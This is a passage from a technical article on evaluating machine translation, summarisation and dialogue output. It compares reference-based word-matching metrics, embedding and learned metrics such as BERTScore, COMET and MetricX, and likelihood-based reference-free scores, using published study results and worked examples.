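| Both, maximum of the two scores | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Both, BLEU's own rule | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The cat sentence scores highest under every rule. BLEU's own rule favors it most, because the sentence begins like the first reference ("but he is not") and continues like the second ("is not sick he"). Adding the second reference allows credit for "sick" and "badly hung over", but it cannot add a penalty for "powerful cat", which matches neither reference. More references let a metric accept more wordings, but they don't help it detect errors.

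A translation's score can vary widely with the choice of reference. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored one Czech machine translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 different human translations, all of them good. Its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100, depending on the reference. The lowest score came from the best human translation, which restructures the sentence.

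### How much a few references cover

A toy model gives a feel for the numbers. (It is only an illustration and has no data behind it.) Suppose a source has 20 acceptable phrasings, writers choose each of them equally often, and a metric recognises a good output only if some reference has the same phrasing. One reference then matches 5% of the good outputs. With k references, written independently, the share is

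1 − (19/20)^k

which is about 19% for 4 references and 56% for 16. Each new reference adds less than the one before, because it is more likely to repeat a phrasing already in the set.

Writers do not choose evenly among phrasings. If half of them pick the most obvious phrasing and the rest spread out over the other 19, then 4 references cover only about 14% of the phrasings on average, and 16 cover 38%. But real metrics give credit for partial matches, so a few references can help more than the model suggests.

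Dialogue should benefit most, since good replies vary widely. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) cut off 1,000 test conversations at every turn, which gave 6,740 contexts. A crowd worker then wrote four different replies to each context, in addition to the original. To test the effect of the extra references, the researchers had people rate five replies (four from dialogue models and one from a person) in each of 100 contexts. They scored the same replies with 11 metrics, taking each metric's highest score across the references.

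All 11 metrics correlated better with human judgments when they were given five references instead of one. Spearman's correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU based on single words and word pairs, and from 0.07 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L. With one reference, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The correlation for the best metric, which uses embeddings, rose from 0.19 to 0.28, but that still makes it a poor indicator of whether a single reply is good.

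The extra references also corrected BLEU's ranking of the human replies. Across the whole test set, BLEU with one reference had ranked them below the replies of three of the four models, but with several references it ranked them first by a wide margin. Some of that margin may come from the study's design, since the human reply under test was one of four new replies that the same worker wrote to a context. Even with several references, two embedding metrics put a model slightly ahead of the humans.

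Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation rose steeply up to about three to five references and levelled off at around eight. They suggest collecting more references for open questions ("What did you do yesterday?") than for narrow ones ("Would you like to dance?"). They also warn that extra references raise the scores of all replies, including dull ones.

### References in an unusual style

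Human translators, like the writers in the second version of the toy model, tend to make the same choices. They often follow the source's word order and sentence structure, which gives their translations a recognisable style called translationese. If every reference is in this style, a metric will give higher scores to systems that write the same way, however many references there are.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this bias. They commissioned a second English–German translation of the 2019 WMT test set, then asked other linguists to paraphrase both translations "as much as possible". In a trial where the request was simply to paraphrase, the linguists had changed very little. Freitag and colleagues then used Kendall's τ to compare BLEU's ranking of the 22 competing systems with the human ranking.

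| References given to BLEU | τ with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 0.77 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

One paraphrase did better than two ordinary translations, and adding the ordinary translations to the paraphrases undid the gain. The rise in τ from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU ranked only about 8 more of the 231 pairs of systems correctly, but the advantage was larger among the best systems, which are the hardest to rank. In the 2018 test, a paraphrased reference made by the same method raised τ from 0.75 to 0.91.

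The best systems' BLEU scores fell from between 42 and 46 with the original reference to between 13 and 15 with its paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues looked at which four-token sequences the top system matched. With the original reference, the most frequent match was a stock phrase for "he said", including punctuation, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrase, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and an earthquake's magnitude. Paraphrases add so little to a mixed set of references because they supply few matches that the ordinary translations don't already provide.

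A second experiment compared three systems. One was trained only on existing translations. The other two were also trained on German text, which made their output more natural, and people rated both higher. With the original reference, BLEU ranked the first system, the most literal, highest, at 39.4 against 37.9 and 34.6. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as people did, although the scores (12.5, 12.7 and 12.9) were so close that a cautious developer might have called it a tie. The researchers wonder whether the field has discarded methods that improved translation because they lowered BLEU scores.

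Human paraphrases cost money, so Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had a version of GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways. The instructions asked for changes to features such as word order, sentence structure, voice, style and formality. One asked for a change of tense, which is an odd way to preserve a meaning, but another run of GPT-3.5 judged that 94.6% of the rewrites kept the original sense. They tested the result on WMT data from 2022, taking the maximum over the 11 references. These are the shares of system pairs that each metric ranked as people did:

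| Metric | One reference | With ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| COMET (trained on human ratings) | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 84.7% | 84.7% |

Extra references help word-matching metrics a lot but help metrics trained on human ratings little or not at all, presumably because the trained metrics already recognise many paraphrases. Even with ten extra references, BLEU still performs worse than both trained metrics do with one reference.

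When Tang and colleagues combined the scores from several references by taking the mean instead of the maximum, the average segment-level correlation for Chinese–English dropped below its single-reference value. With the maximum, removing the rewrites that had changed the meaning made almost no difference. A bad rewrite is rarely the closest reference, so it seldom affects the maximum, but it is always included in the mean.

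Extra references helped BLEU in this study but not in the one with human paraphrases. One possible explanation is that chance differences in word choice mostly cancel out over a whole test set, but a preference for the references' style remains, and a second translation in that style can't correct it. Rewrites that deliberately vary the style can, and so can a single thorough paraphrase.

### Good references against many references

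A test organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between one expensive translation and several cheap ones. Zouhar and Bojar studied this choice using English–Czech news and four human translations of the same text. Two came from ordinary translation agencies, one from a better agency, and one from academic specialists in translation, who put great effort into it. Zouhar and Bojar measured agreement on single segments with six metrics, including BLEU, chrF and two versions of COMET, and averaged the results.

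The average τ was 0.129 with the weakest reference translation, 0.141 with the other ordinary one, 0.154 with the better agency's and only 0.147 with the specialists'. The specialists had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, so the machine translations, which were more literal, matched theirs less well. Restructuring therefore hurt here, although it had helped for English–German. The level of evaluation may explain the difference. A reference that shares few words with any candidate makes each segment's score noisier, but it no longer favours literal systems, and removing that bias matters more when the scores cover a whole test set. Zouhar and Bojar also expect the specialists' translations to become more useful as machine translations become more fluent.

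Averaging over all four translations raised τ to 0.166, and taking the maximum gave nearly the same result (0.165). But the better agency's translation and one ordinary translation also reached 0.166. The two ordinary translations together reached 0.145, less than the better agency's alone, even though the study assumed that these two options cost the same. On a small budget, buying high-quality references for some segments worked better than buying a second cheap one for every segment. In samples from a larger pool that included edited versions of the translations, the gains became negligible after about seven references.

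Editing was another inexpensive way to improve references. In most cases a reference worked better after revision, even when the reviser was a bilingual layperson.

In this data set, the choice of metric mattered more than the references. BLEU's τ rose from 0.082 with the worst translation to 0.134 with the average of all four. The 2022 version of COMET reached 0.189 with the worst translation alone, and an earlier version that used no reference reached 0.171. The data set is small, covers only one language pair, and can't show how well the metrics rank whole systems.

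### News summaries with poor references

For summaries, the quality of the references is a more basic problem. The references in the CNN and Daily Mail collection are the highlights that the news sites published with their articles. The sites did not write them to stand alone as summaries, and some contain facts that the article lacks or refer to other articles.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) describes a study in which researchers hired freelance writers to produce better reference summaries. Crowd workers rated the new summaries higher than the original references on all three measures, with averages of 0.93 against 0.64, 4.39 against 3.59, and 4.26 against 3.45. Oliva and colleagues report that replacing the original references with the freelancers' summaries also improved ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness, which is whether a summary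 stays true to its article.

*References Matter* confirms in another way that the original highlights are weak. The SummEval data include ten more summaries of each article, written by crowd workers. The researchers scored the original highlights against these ten, as if the highlights were a system's output. With one exception, the word-matching metrics ranked the highlights below every automatic system, including systems from 2017 trained to imitate such highlights.

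#### More stable rankings

The main experiments in *References Matter* vary the number of references. One of them extends the earlier test of how much system rankings change with the choice of reference. The table gives the average τ between rankings that each use one reference per article. GUMSum is the collection covering 12 genres.

| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | GUMSum, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|
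| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Rankings generally became more stable with more references. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum rule needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. ROUGE was more stable with the mean rule, and ROUGE-L overtook BERTScore once there were more than three references. This is consistent with how the two rules work, since the maximum can jump when a new reference happens to resemble one system's output, while the mean averages that effect over all the references. The GUMSum figures are rougher because four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by a third.

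A metric can be stable across references and still be inaccurate. BLEURT ranks the four GUMSum systems in nearly the same order whichever reference it uses, but its scores for individual summaries have little relation to human judgments.

#### Better agreement on old summaries only

The other experiment measured how well metrics agreed with human ratings of single summaries. On SummEval, more references consistently raised the correlation. With one reference, BLEURT usually agreed with people less well than ROUGE did, but with more it overtook the word-matching metrics. BERTScore had the highest correlation for coherence, fluency and relevance, while METEOR and the mean version of ROUGE did better for consistency. Researchers comparing metrics on the same summaries and human ratings could therefore recommend different ones depending on whether they used one reference or ten.

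On GUMSum, more references had no effect on the correlation or lowered it slightly. *References Matter* therefore overstates its results when it concludes that extra references "consistently" improve agreement with people.

Any of several differences between the two sets could be responsible. The rated SummEval summaries come from older systems, some of them poor. The GUMSum summaries come from four language models, whose average ratings all lay between 4 and 5 and never differed by more than half a point on any quality. A metric therefore has much smaller differences to detect, and the raters' inconsistency accounts for more of them. The human references were no better than the candidates, so a candidate's distance from them indicates little about its quality. GUMSum's writers also followed strict guidelines and produced similar summaries, so a fifth reference adds less than it would on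 SummEval. Finally, GUMSum has only 48 documents.

*References Matter* emphasizes the quality of the outputs most, and cites earlier work in which metrics agreed less with human judgments as summaries improved. If that is right, much of the published evidence for using more references applies mainly to outputs few developers now need to score. Tang and colleagues also found that extra references improved almost every metric on summaries, but they too used the SummEval data.

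### References written by stronger models

When human-written references are no better than the candidates, a strong language model might write better ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* uses references written by language models to evaluate small models, and cites a finding that people preferred language models' summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on answers to the open-ended requests that people send to chatbots, a task for which it seems poorly suited. Each of the 889 requests came with two chatbot answers and a user's judgement of which was better. Nine language models wrote references. With five of these references, BLEU agreed with the user 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time, and two strong reward models, which are trained on human preferences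 to score answers, agreed roughly 76% to 78% of the time.

Most of that success came from the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, and using five good references instead of one added only about two points. A single reference from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, and the many unmatched words outweighed the useful matches.

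One request was for the world population in 2000, written in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer had the same language labels and figure of 6.1 billion as the reference, while the other gave a wrong figure. In this case, a few matching words reflected whether the answer was correct and followed the instructions. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where the same expression can be written differently in two correct solutions.

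*References Matter* found that summaries from different language models resemble one another much more than summaries from different people do, especially in meaning and sentence structure. Five references written by five models may therefore cover fewer of the acceptable outputs than five written by people. They could also favour candidates that share the models' habits, much as ordinary human translations favour systems that translate literally.

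## Comparing meaning with a reference: embeddings and trained metrics

Each added reference lets a metric accept a few more wordings. A more general solution is to compare meanings instead of spellings, so that "sick" in the candidate can match "ill" in the reference even if no reference contains "sick". Metrics can do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. Some metrics compare these lists with a fixed formula, while others train a network on human ratings to score the texts.

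### BERTScore step by step

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) starts from a case that BLEU gets wrong. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same as the reference.

BERTScore runs the candidate and the reference separately through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which was trained to predict missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. The model splits each sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an embedding (a list of numbers) for each token. These embeddings are contextual, so "cold" has different embeddings in "a cold beer" and "a bad cold". Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed embedding.

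The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. BERTScore computes it for every pair of a candidate token and a reference token. With a two-word candidate and a three-word reference, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

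| | Reference word 1 | Reference word 2 | Reference word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate word 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Candidate word 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The matching is greedy, so each word takes the most similar word on the other side, even if another word has already taken it. Precision looks at the candidate's words. Their best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, and the average is 0.80. Recall looks at the reference's words, whose best matches are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.70. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE:

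F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.70 / (0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.75

An optional variant gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If the three reference words had weights of 3, 1 and 2, recall would be (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7) / 6, or about 0.77. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting helped only slightly and inconsistently on translations, so they left it out of most experiments.

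BERTScore doesn't train on human ratings, but its choice of embeddings depends on them. Each layer of a language model has its own embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues used the human ratings in the 2016 WMT data to choose the best layer of each model.

### Other ways to match: MoverScore and YiSi-1

Greedy matching lets one candidate word stand in for several reference words at no cost. In the example, candidate word 2 is the best match for both reference words 2 and 3. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, instead treat the comparison as a transport problem. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its words, and the metric looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from the candidate's words to the reference's words:

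distance = the smallest possible sum of (weight moved from i to j) × (distance between i and j)

Suppose that the words in each text have equal weight, so that each candidate word has 1/2 to give and each reference word needs 1/3. Candidate word 2 can supply all of reference word 3, which leaves it with 1/6 for reference word 2. Candidate word 1 has to supply the other 1/6, at a similarity of only 0.4. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine, the cheapest plan costs 0.317, equivalent to an average similarity of 0.683. (MoverScore itself uses Euclidean distance and idf weights, and it can move pairs of words as well as single ones.)

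This is more elegant than greedy matching, but it makes little difference. When Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same embeddings, the correlation with human ratings for Czech–English was 0.665 with transport and 0.655 with BERTScore's matching, and for Latvian–English it was 0.712 with both. The embeddings mattered far more. Averaged over seven language pairs, MoverScore's correlation was 0.471 with word2vec, 0.725 with BERT, and 0.743 with a BERT model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

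YiSi-1, whose name comes from the Cantonese word for "meaning", is closer to BERTScore but always weights words by rarity. In the version that Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, describes, a word's weight is

log(1 + (N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of reference sentences and n the number that contain the word. In a test set of 1,000 sentences, a word like "he" that occurs in 400 of them would have a weight of about 1.3, and a word like "hangover" that occurs in one would have a weight of 6.2. YiSi-1 also favours recall when it combines the two averages, so a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.70 give 0.73 instead of 0.75. Optionally, it uses a parser to check who did what to whom.

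### Learning the score from human ratings

All three metrics use a formula that somebody designed by hand. A learned metric replaces the formula with a network, whose parameters its developers adjust until its predictions come close to human ratings. The usual measure of how far off the predictions are, called the loss, is the mean squared error:

loss = the average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

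An error of 20 points therefore counts four times as much as an error of 10.

#### BLEURT

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the candidate and the reference to BERT as one input, so each word's embedding can depend on both sentences. BERT also produces an embedding for a special token that represents the whole pair, and a weighted sum of that embedding's values gives the predicted rating.

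Human ratings were scarce, with only 5,360 records in the training set for the 2017 WMT test, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on pairs of texts they generated automatically. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by replacing words with BERT's predictions, translating the text into another language and back, or deleting words at random. The model learned to predict several properties of each pair, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one text entails or contradicts the other. The researchers then trained it on the human ratings, which for WMT are direct assessments. BLEURT's score therefore predicts the rating people would give, on the same scale as the ratings it was trained on.

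#### COMET

COMET also reads the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, pass the source (s), the candidate (h) and the reference (r) separately through a multilingual language model and average the token embeddings into one embedding for each text. They then calculate how the candidate's embedding relates to the other two, number by number. If two of the candidate's numbers were 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference's were 0.5 and 0.2, the differences would be 0 and 0.6 and the products 0.25 and 0.16. The input to the final network is a single long list:

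[h; r; h × s; h × r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

Adding the source's own embedding to the list made almost no difference, though the products and differences that involve the source did help.

The meaning of COMET's output depends on the ratings behind it. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 173,000 examples to predict how much editing a translation needs, so there a low number is good. Another version learned to predict MQM scores from 12,000 customer support messages. A third learned only from comparisons. In training, it sees a better candidate h⁺ and a worse one h⁻, and the loss is

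max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the better candidate is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference, by at least a margin ε. This version turns the distances into a score between 0 and 1, but the score doesn't predict a rating on any human scale.

*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) added versions of COMET that predict direct assessments. The widely used COMET-22 also predicts them and was trained on ratings from the WMT tests of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. Direct assessments are still the most abundant training data for such metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), even though WMT has moved to MQM and ESA.

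#### MetricX

Google's *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) starts from a much larger language model, mT5-XXL, which has 13 billion parameters. The input is plain text, with the labels "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:" marking its three parts, and the training loss is again the mean squared error.

MetricX-24 is trained in two stages because direct assessments and MQM ratings have different strengths. The first stage uses direct assessments, which cover nearly 50 language pairs but are noisy, so each rater's scores are standardised beforehand. The second stage uses mainly MQM ratings, which come from professionals but covered only four language pairs. The metric's score is a predicted MQM penalty from 0 (best) to 25. A score of 5 corresponds to roughly one major error, which makes it easier to interpret than a BERTScore of 0.93.

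*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the 2025 version of MetricX, which builds on Google's Gemma 3 model and is trained on both kinds of rating, with a label indicating the score type. COMET and MetricX also have variants that don't use a reference.

### What they gained over counting words

The original evaluations showed a large improvement on single translations. In the table, the first two rows come from Sellam and colleagues, and the third is an average over eight language pairs from Rei and colleagues. The figures are Kendall's τ correlations with human ratings. The tests differ too much for meaningful comparisons between rows.

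| WMT test | BLEU | BERTScore | Trained metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, into English | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.63 (BLEURT) |
| 2018, into English | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 (BLEURT) |
| 2019, from English | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 (COMET, trained on comparisons) |

Most of the gain over BLEU in the first two tests came from the embeddings, and a smaller part came from the human ratings. YiSi-1 did about as well as BERTScore. For German–English in 2018, Lo reports a τ of 0.544 for YiSi-1, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. Pretraining BLEURT on altered Wikipedia text also helped, since without it the τ for 2017 was 0.60.

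BLEU already did well at scoring whole systems, which left much less room for improvement. Across the 16 German–English systems of 2018, Pearson's r with human scores was 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. The gain on summaries was small too. Zhao and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of how well each summary in a 2008 evaluation met the reader's need. Pearson's r was 0.70 for ROUGE-1, 0.72 for BERTScore and 0.74 for MoverScore. Summarization systems then mostly copied sentences from the articles, which suits a metric that matches words.

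The general order has held for translation. In the 2024 WMT test, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked MetricX-24 above COMET and BLEURT, followed by YiSi-1 and BERTScore, with BLEU close to the bottom.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

BERTScore averages over words, so it can dilute a serious error just as BLEU does. The hangover sentence illustrates this with invented cosines. If ten of the reference's eleven words find a match at 0.98 in "but he is not ill he only has quite a cat", and "hangover" matches "cat" at 0.60, the recall is 0.95. If every word of the reference finds a reasonable match at 0.85 in the correct paraphrase, "he isn't sick though just badly hung over", the recall is 0.85, so the wrong sentence scores higher.

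Weighting words by rarity helps in this case. If "hangover" has a weight of 6.2 and the other ten words have 1.3 each, the recall of the sentence with the cat falls to about 0.86, almost the same as the paraphrase's recall. But the same weighting also reduces the penalty for dropping a common word such as "not".

Cosine similarity can also overstate how close two words are in meaning. A language model learns its embeddings by predicting words from their surroundings, and "Tuesday" and "Thursday" appear in much the same surroundings, as do "1989" and "1998". Zhao and colleagues tested metrics on short replies that put structured facts about places into words, and no metric reached even a moderate correlation with human ratings. MoverScore's best correlation with ratings of informativeness was 0.30 on one data set and 0.21 on the other. The researchers speculated that embeddings represent names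 and numbers poorly.

Metrics can also be tested on word order. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", only some of which mean the same thing. They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU fell from 0.71 on ordinary pairs of questions to 0.53 on these reworded pairs. BERTScore fell from 0.76 to 0.69, which they call a slight drop. BERTScore is clearly better than BLEU here, but it still gets nearly a third of the comparisons wrong.

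The same experiment included a BERT model trained to recognise paraphrases. It scored 0.96 on ordinary questions but only 0.35 on the scrambled ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding scrambled pairs to its training data raised the second score to 0.83. Training can teach a model to detect a type of error, but apparently only if the training data contain it. BLEURT's training on contradictions should therefore help it with negation, while BERTScore's formula has nothing comparable.

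### Scores in a narrow band

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore's values stay within a much smaller part of that range, because contextual embeddings tend to be fairly similar even for unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They make a million pairs of random sentences, take the average score b of these meaningless pairs, and convert each score:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

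If b were 0.85, scores of 0.90 and 0.96 would become 0.33 and 0.73. Rescaling only makes the scores easier to read, and doesn't change the ranking of candidates or the correlation with human ratings. b must be computed separately for each language and embedding model.

BERTScore's narrow range matters when comparing gains across metrics. *References Matter* points out that a 10-point gain in BERTScore may be a much larger improvement than a 10-point gain in ROUGE-1. For the same reason, a half-point difference is hard to interpret on its own. The WMT organisers now also publish analyses that relate differences in each metric's scores to statistically significant differences in human ratings.

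### Errors, languages and domains missing from the training data

A learned metric can only learn from translations that somebody has rated. Sellam and colleagues warned in 2020 that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, because those systems made different errors. The ratings also contain few empty strings or unrelated sentences, because real translation systems seldom return them.

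Juraska and colleagues created several kinds of artificial bad translations and counted how often a metric gave the better translation in each pair the higher score. The middle column shows results for the new model when the second stage of its training used only MQM ratings. The last column shows results for the final version, which was also trained on direct assessments and on artificial errors labelled with MQM penalties.

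| Bad translation | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24, MQM ratings alone | MetricX-24, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 88% | 81% | 99% |
| Part of the text missing | 58% | 69% | 96% |
| Whole translation repeated | 38% | 88% | 99% |
| Final punctuation missing | 66% | 84% | 82% |

Without artificial examples, a model with 13 billion parameters was no better than chance at telling a translation from an empty string. MetricX-23 had trained on empty strings, which explains its perfect score. A few artificial examples fixed most of these faults. The second stage of training used only one of each kind for every 5,000 other examples, and none of repeated translations, which the models learned to recognise anyway. But the other test errors were made in the same way as the training errors, so the last column is little evidence of how well the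 models detect types of error that nobody has thought of. Juraska and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

Independent tests suggest that such gaps remain. The 2025 WMT evaluation included challenge sets, which are examples designed to expose a metric's weaknesses. Lavie and colleagues report that current metrics, as a group, still scored fluent text too highly when it was unrelated to the source. The metrics also showed systematic gender bias, gave unstable scores to poor or unusual outputs, and agreed poorly with people on languages with little data. The 2024 challenge sets covered African languages, biomedical text, more than a hundred linguistic phenomena, and odd outputs such as empty strings or the wrong language. Freitag and colleagues conclude from these sets that developers should test metrics on a much wider range of languages, domains and translation quality.

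The training experiments for MetricX-24 show that a metric can get worse at judging some languages as it trains. After the first stage, it agreed fairly well with direct assessments in eight language pairs. That agreement dropped quickly once the second stage began, because the MQM ratings used there covered so few languages. Mixing in one direct assessment for every four MQM ratings restored the agreement.

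COMET's first results are more mixed. The version trained on editing effort was tested on several languages for which its training data had no ratings. It agreed with people less well than BERTScore on Gujarati, Kazakh and Russian, but better on Finnish, Lithuanian and Chinese. The losses contradict the claim by Rei and colleagues that all their versions won "across the board". The multilingual language model seems to transfer what it learned about quality to some new languages and not to others.

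Among the older metrics at WMT 2025, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which aren't trained on ratings, did best on single segments. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The texts were longer than before and deliberately difficult, and the languages included Bhojpuri and Icelandic. This unfamiliar material may be one reason for the result, since a metric with a fixed formula can't overfit to ratings.

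Poor-quality ratings are a problem too. Juraska and colleagues left out the 2021 direct assessments of translations into English because including them made the metric worse.

### The same content in other words

The score still depends on the reference, as BERTScore's unstable rankings on the 12-genre summaries showed. *References Matter* scored the human summaries of an article against one another, and these scores varied much more on every metric than the language models' scores did. A model's apparent lead can therefore be smaller than the change in score from using a different reference.

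In translation, a metric can depend less on the reference if it also takes the source text as input. MetricX-24 was trained on examples with and without references, partly to teach it to ignore bad ones. Even so, its developers replaced the Chinese–English references in their test data because those references were known to be poor.

A harder problem is that these metrics are built to check for the same content as the reference, as Zhao and colleagues openly say. A text that conveys the reference's meaning should get a perfect score, and one that contains more or less can lose points. This is reasonable for translation, where the source fixes the content and translators mainly choose the words, but it fits summaries less well. *References Matter* found that different people's summaries of the same article were fairly similar in sentence structure but less similar in meaning, as one would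 expect if the writers chose different points to include.

Comparing meaning with a reference hardly suits dialogue, because valid replies can mean different things. If the reference reply to the film invitation is "Sure, what's on?", an embedding metric can give "Great, which film?" a high score, which BLEU can't. But "I can't, I'm working late" is also a valid reply, and it can be expected to score low because its meaning differs from the reference. Better embeddings wouldn't fix this, since they would only separate the two meanings more clearly.

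Image captions fall between these cases, since two people may describe different parts of the same picture. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human judgements of 12 captioning systems, using about five reference captions per image. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, −0.11 for precision and 0.32 for F1. One likely reason is that precision penalises a caption for correct details that no reference mentions, while recall measures only how much of the reference the caption covers. A metric that also used the image reached 0.94, although its developers had trained it on captions from the same data set.

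## Scoring without a reference by likelihood, questions or trained models

With a reference-based metric, an image caption can lose points for a correct detail that no reference mentions. Comparing the caption with the image avoids this, as does comparing a summary with its article or a translation with its source. But a reference-free metric still needs a standard for good output, which developers have taken from a second text generator, questions about the source, or human ratings of earlier outputs. Each of these depends on human writing or judgement somewhere in its training, so "reference-free" only means that nobody has to write a reference for each new source.

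### The probability of the candidate under another model

A translation model writes a sentence one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source and on the tokens already written. One can also run the model over a translation that some other system wrote and read off the probability of each token. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, turn these probabilities into a metric called Prism. Its reference-free form is Prism-src:

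Prism-src = the average, over the candidate's tokens, of log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

If a candidate's three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 (invented numbers), their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, and the score is the average, −1.07. If the last token had a probability of 0.9, the score would be −0.34. The maximum is 0, and a single improbable token can greatly lower a short sentence's score. Averaging the logarithms instead of adding them keeps long translations from scoring lower just because they are long.

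Prism-src replaces the reference with a translation model's predictions of how the sentence should continue. Thompson and Post trained the model on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages and used no human ratings. In every language pair in the 2019 WMT data, Prism-src's scores for single segments agreed with human judgments better than those of any reference-free metric other teams had entered.

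The same model can score a candidate given the reference instead of the source, which shows how much the reference adds. Thompson and Post found that the reference-based version did significantly better in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which their model also translated better than the best competing system (21.8 BLEU against 20.1). For Chinese–English, it was 19.2 BLEU points behind the best system. They infer that the model can evaluate weaker systems without references but needs them to evaluate stronger ones. One language pair is weak evidence for this, and the German–Czech systems were also unusual because they were trained without any translated sentence pairs.

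*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) applies the same calculation to summaries, using BART, a pretrained model that reads one text and generates another. It can compute the likelihood of the candidate summary given the reference, of the reference given the candidate, or of the candidate given the source article. Only the last, which the paper calls faithfulness, needs no reference.

One of their tests used 373 sentences from articles, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. One column of the table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the correct sentence higher. The other two columns give Pearson's r with human ratings of factual correctness on two other sets of summaries, one from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and one from XSum. The XSum summaries reword their articles more.

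| Method | Correct sentence preferred | CNN and Daily Mail, r | XSum, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 71.3% | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| BARTScore, plain BART | 68.4% | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| BARTScore, BART trained to summarise | 83.6% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| People | 83.9% | – | – |

Plain BART was trained to restore damaged text, and nothing in that training particularly favours a summary as the output for an article. Training it on CNN and Daily Mail summaries brought its score on the sentence pairs to 83.6%, level with people. Further training on paraphrases lowered the score to 78.8%, which makes sense because a summary is not a paraphrase of its article. The method therefore replaces the reference with a summariser that learned from thousands of published highlights.

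A likelihood score depends on both how well the source supports the words and how common the words are. An apt but rare phrase lowers the score, while a fluent falsehood of a familiar kind may lower it very little. This may partly explain the low correlation on XSum. Another BART model had written those summaries, and two models of the same type may well assign high probability to the same errors. But ROUGE-2 and BERTScore also did badly there, so the summaries may just be hard to check.

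### Questions from one text, answers from the other

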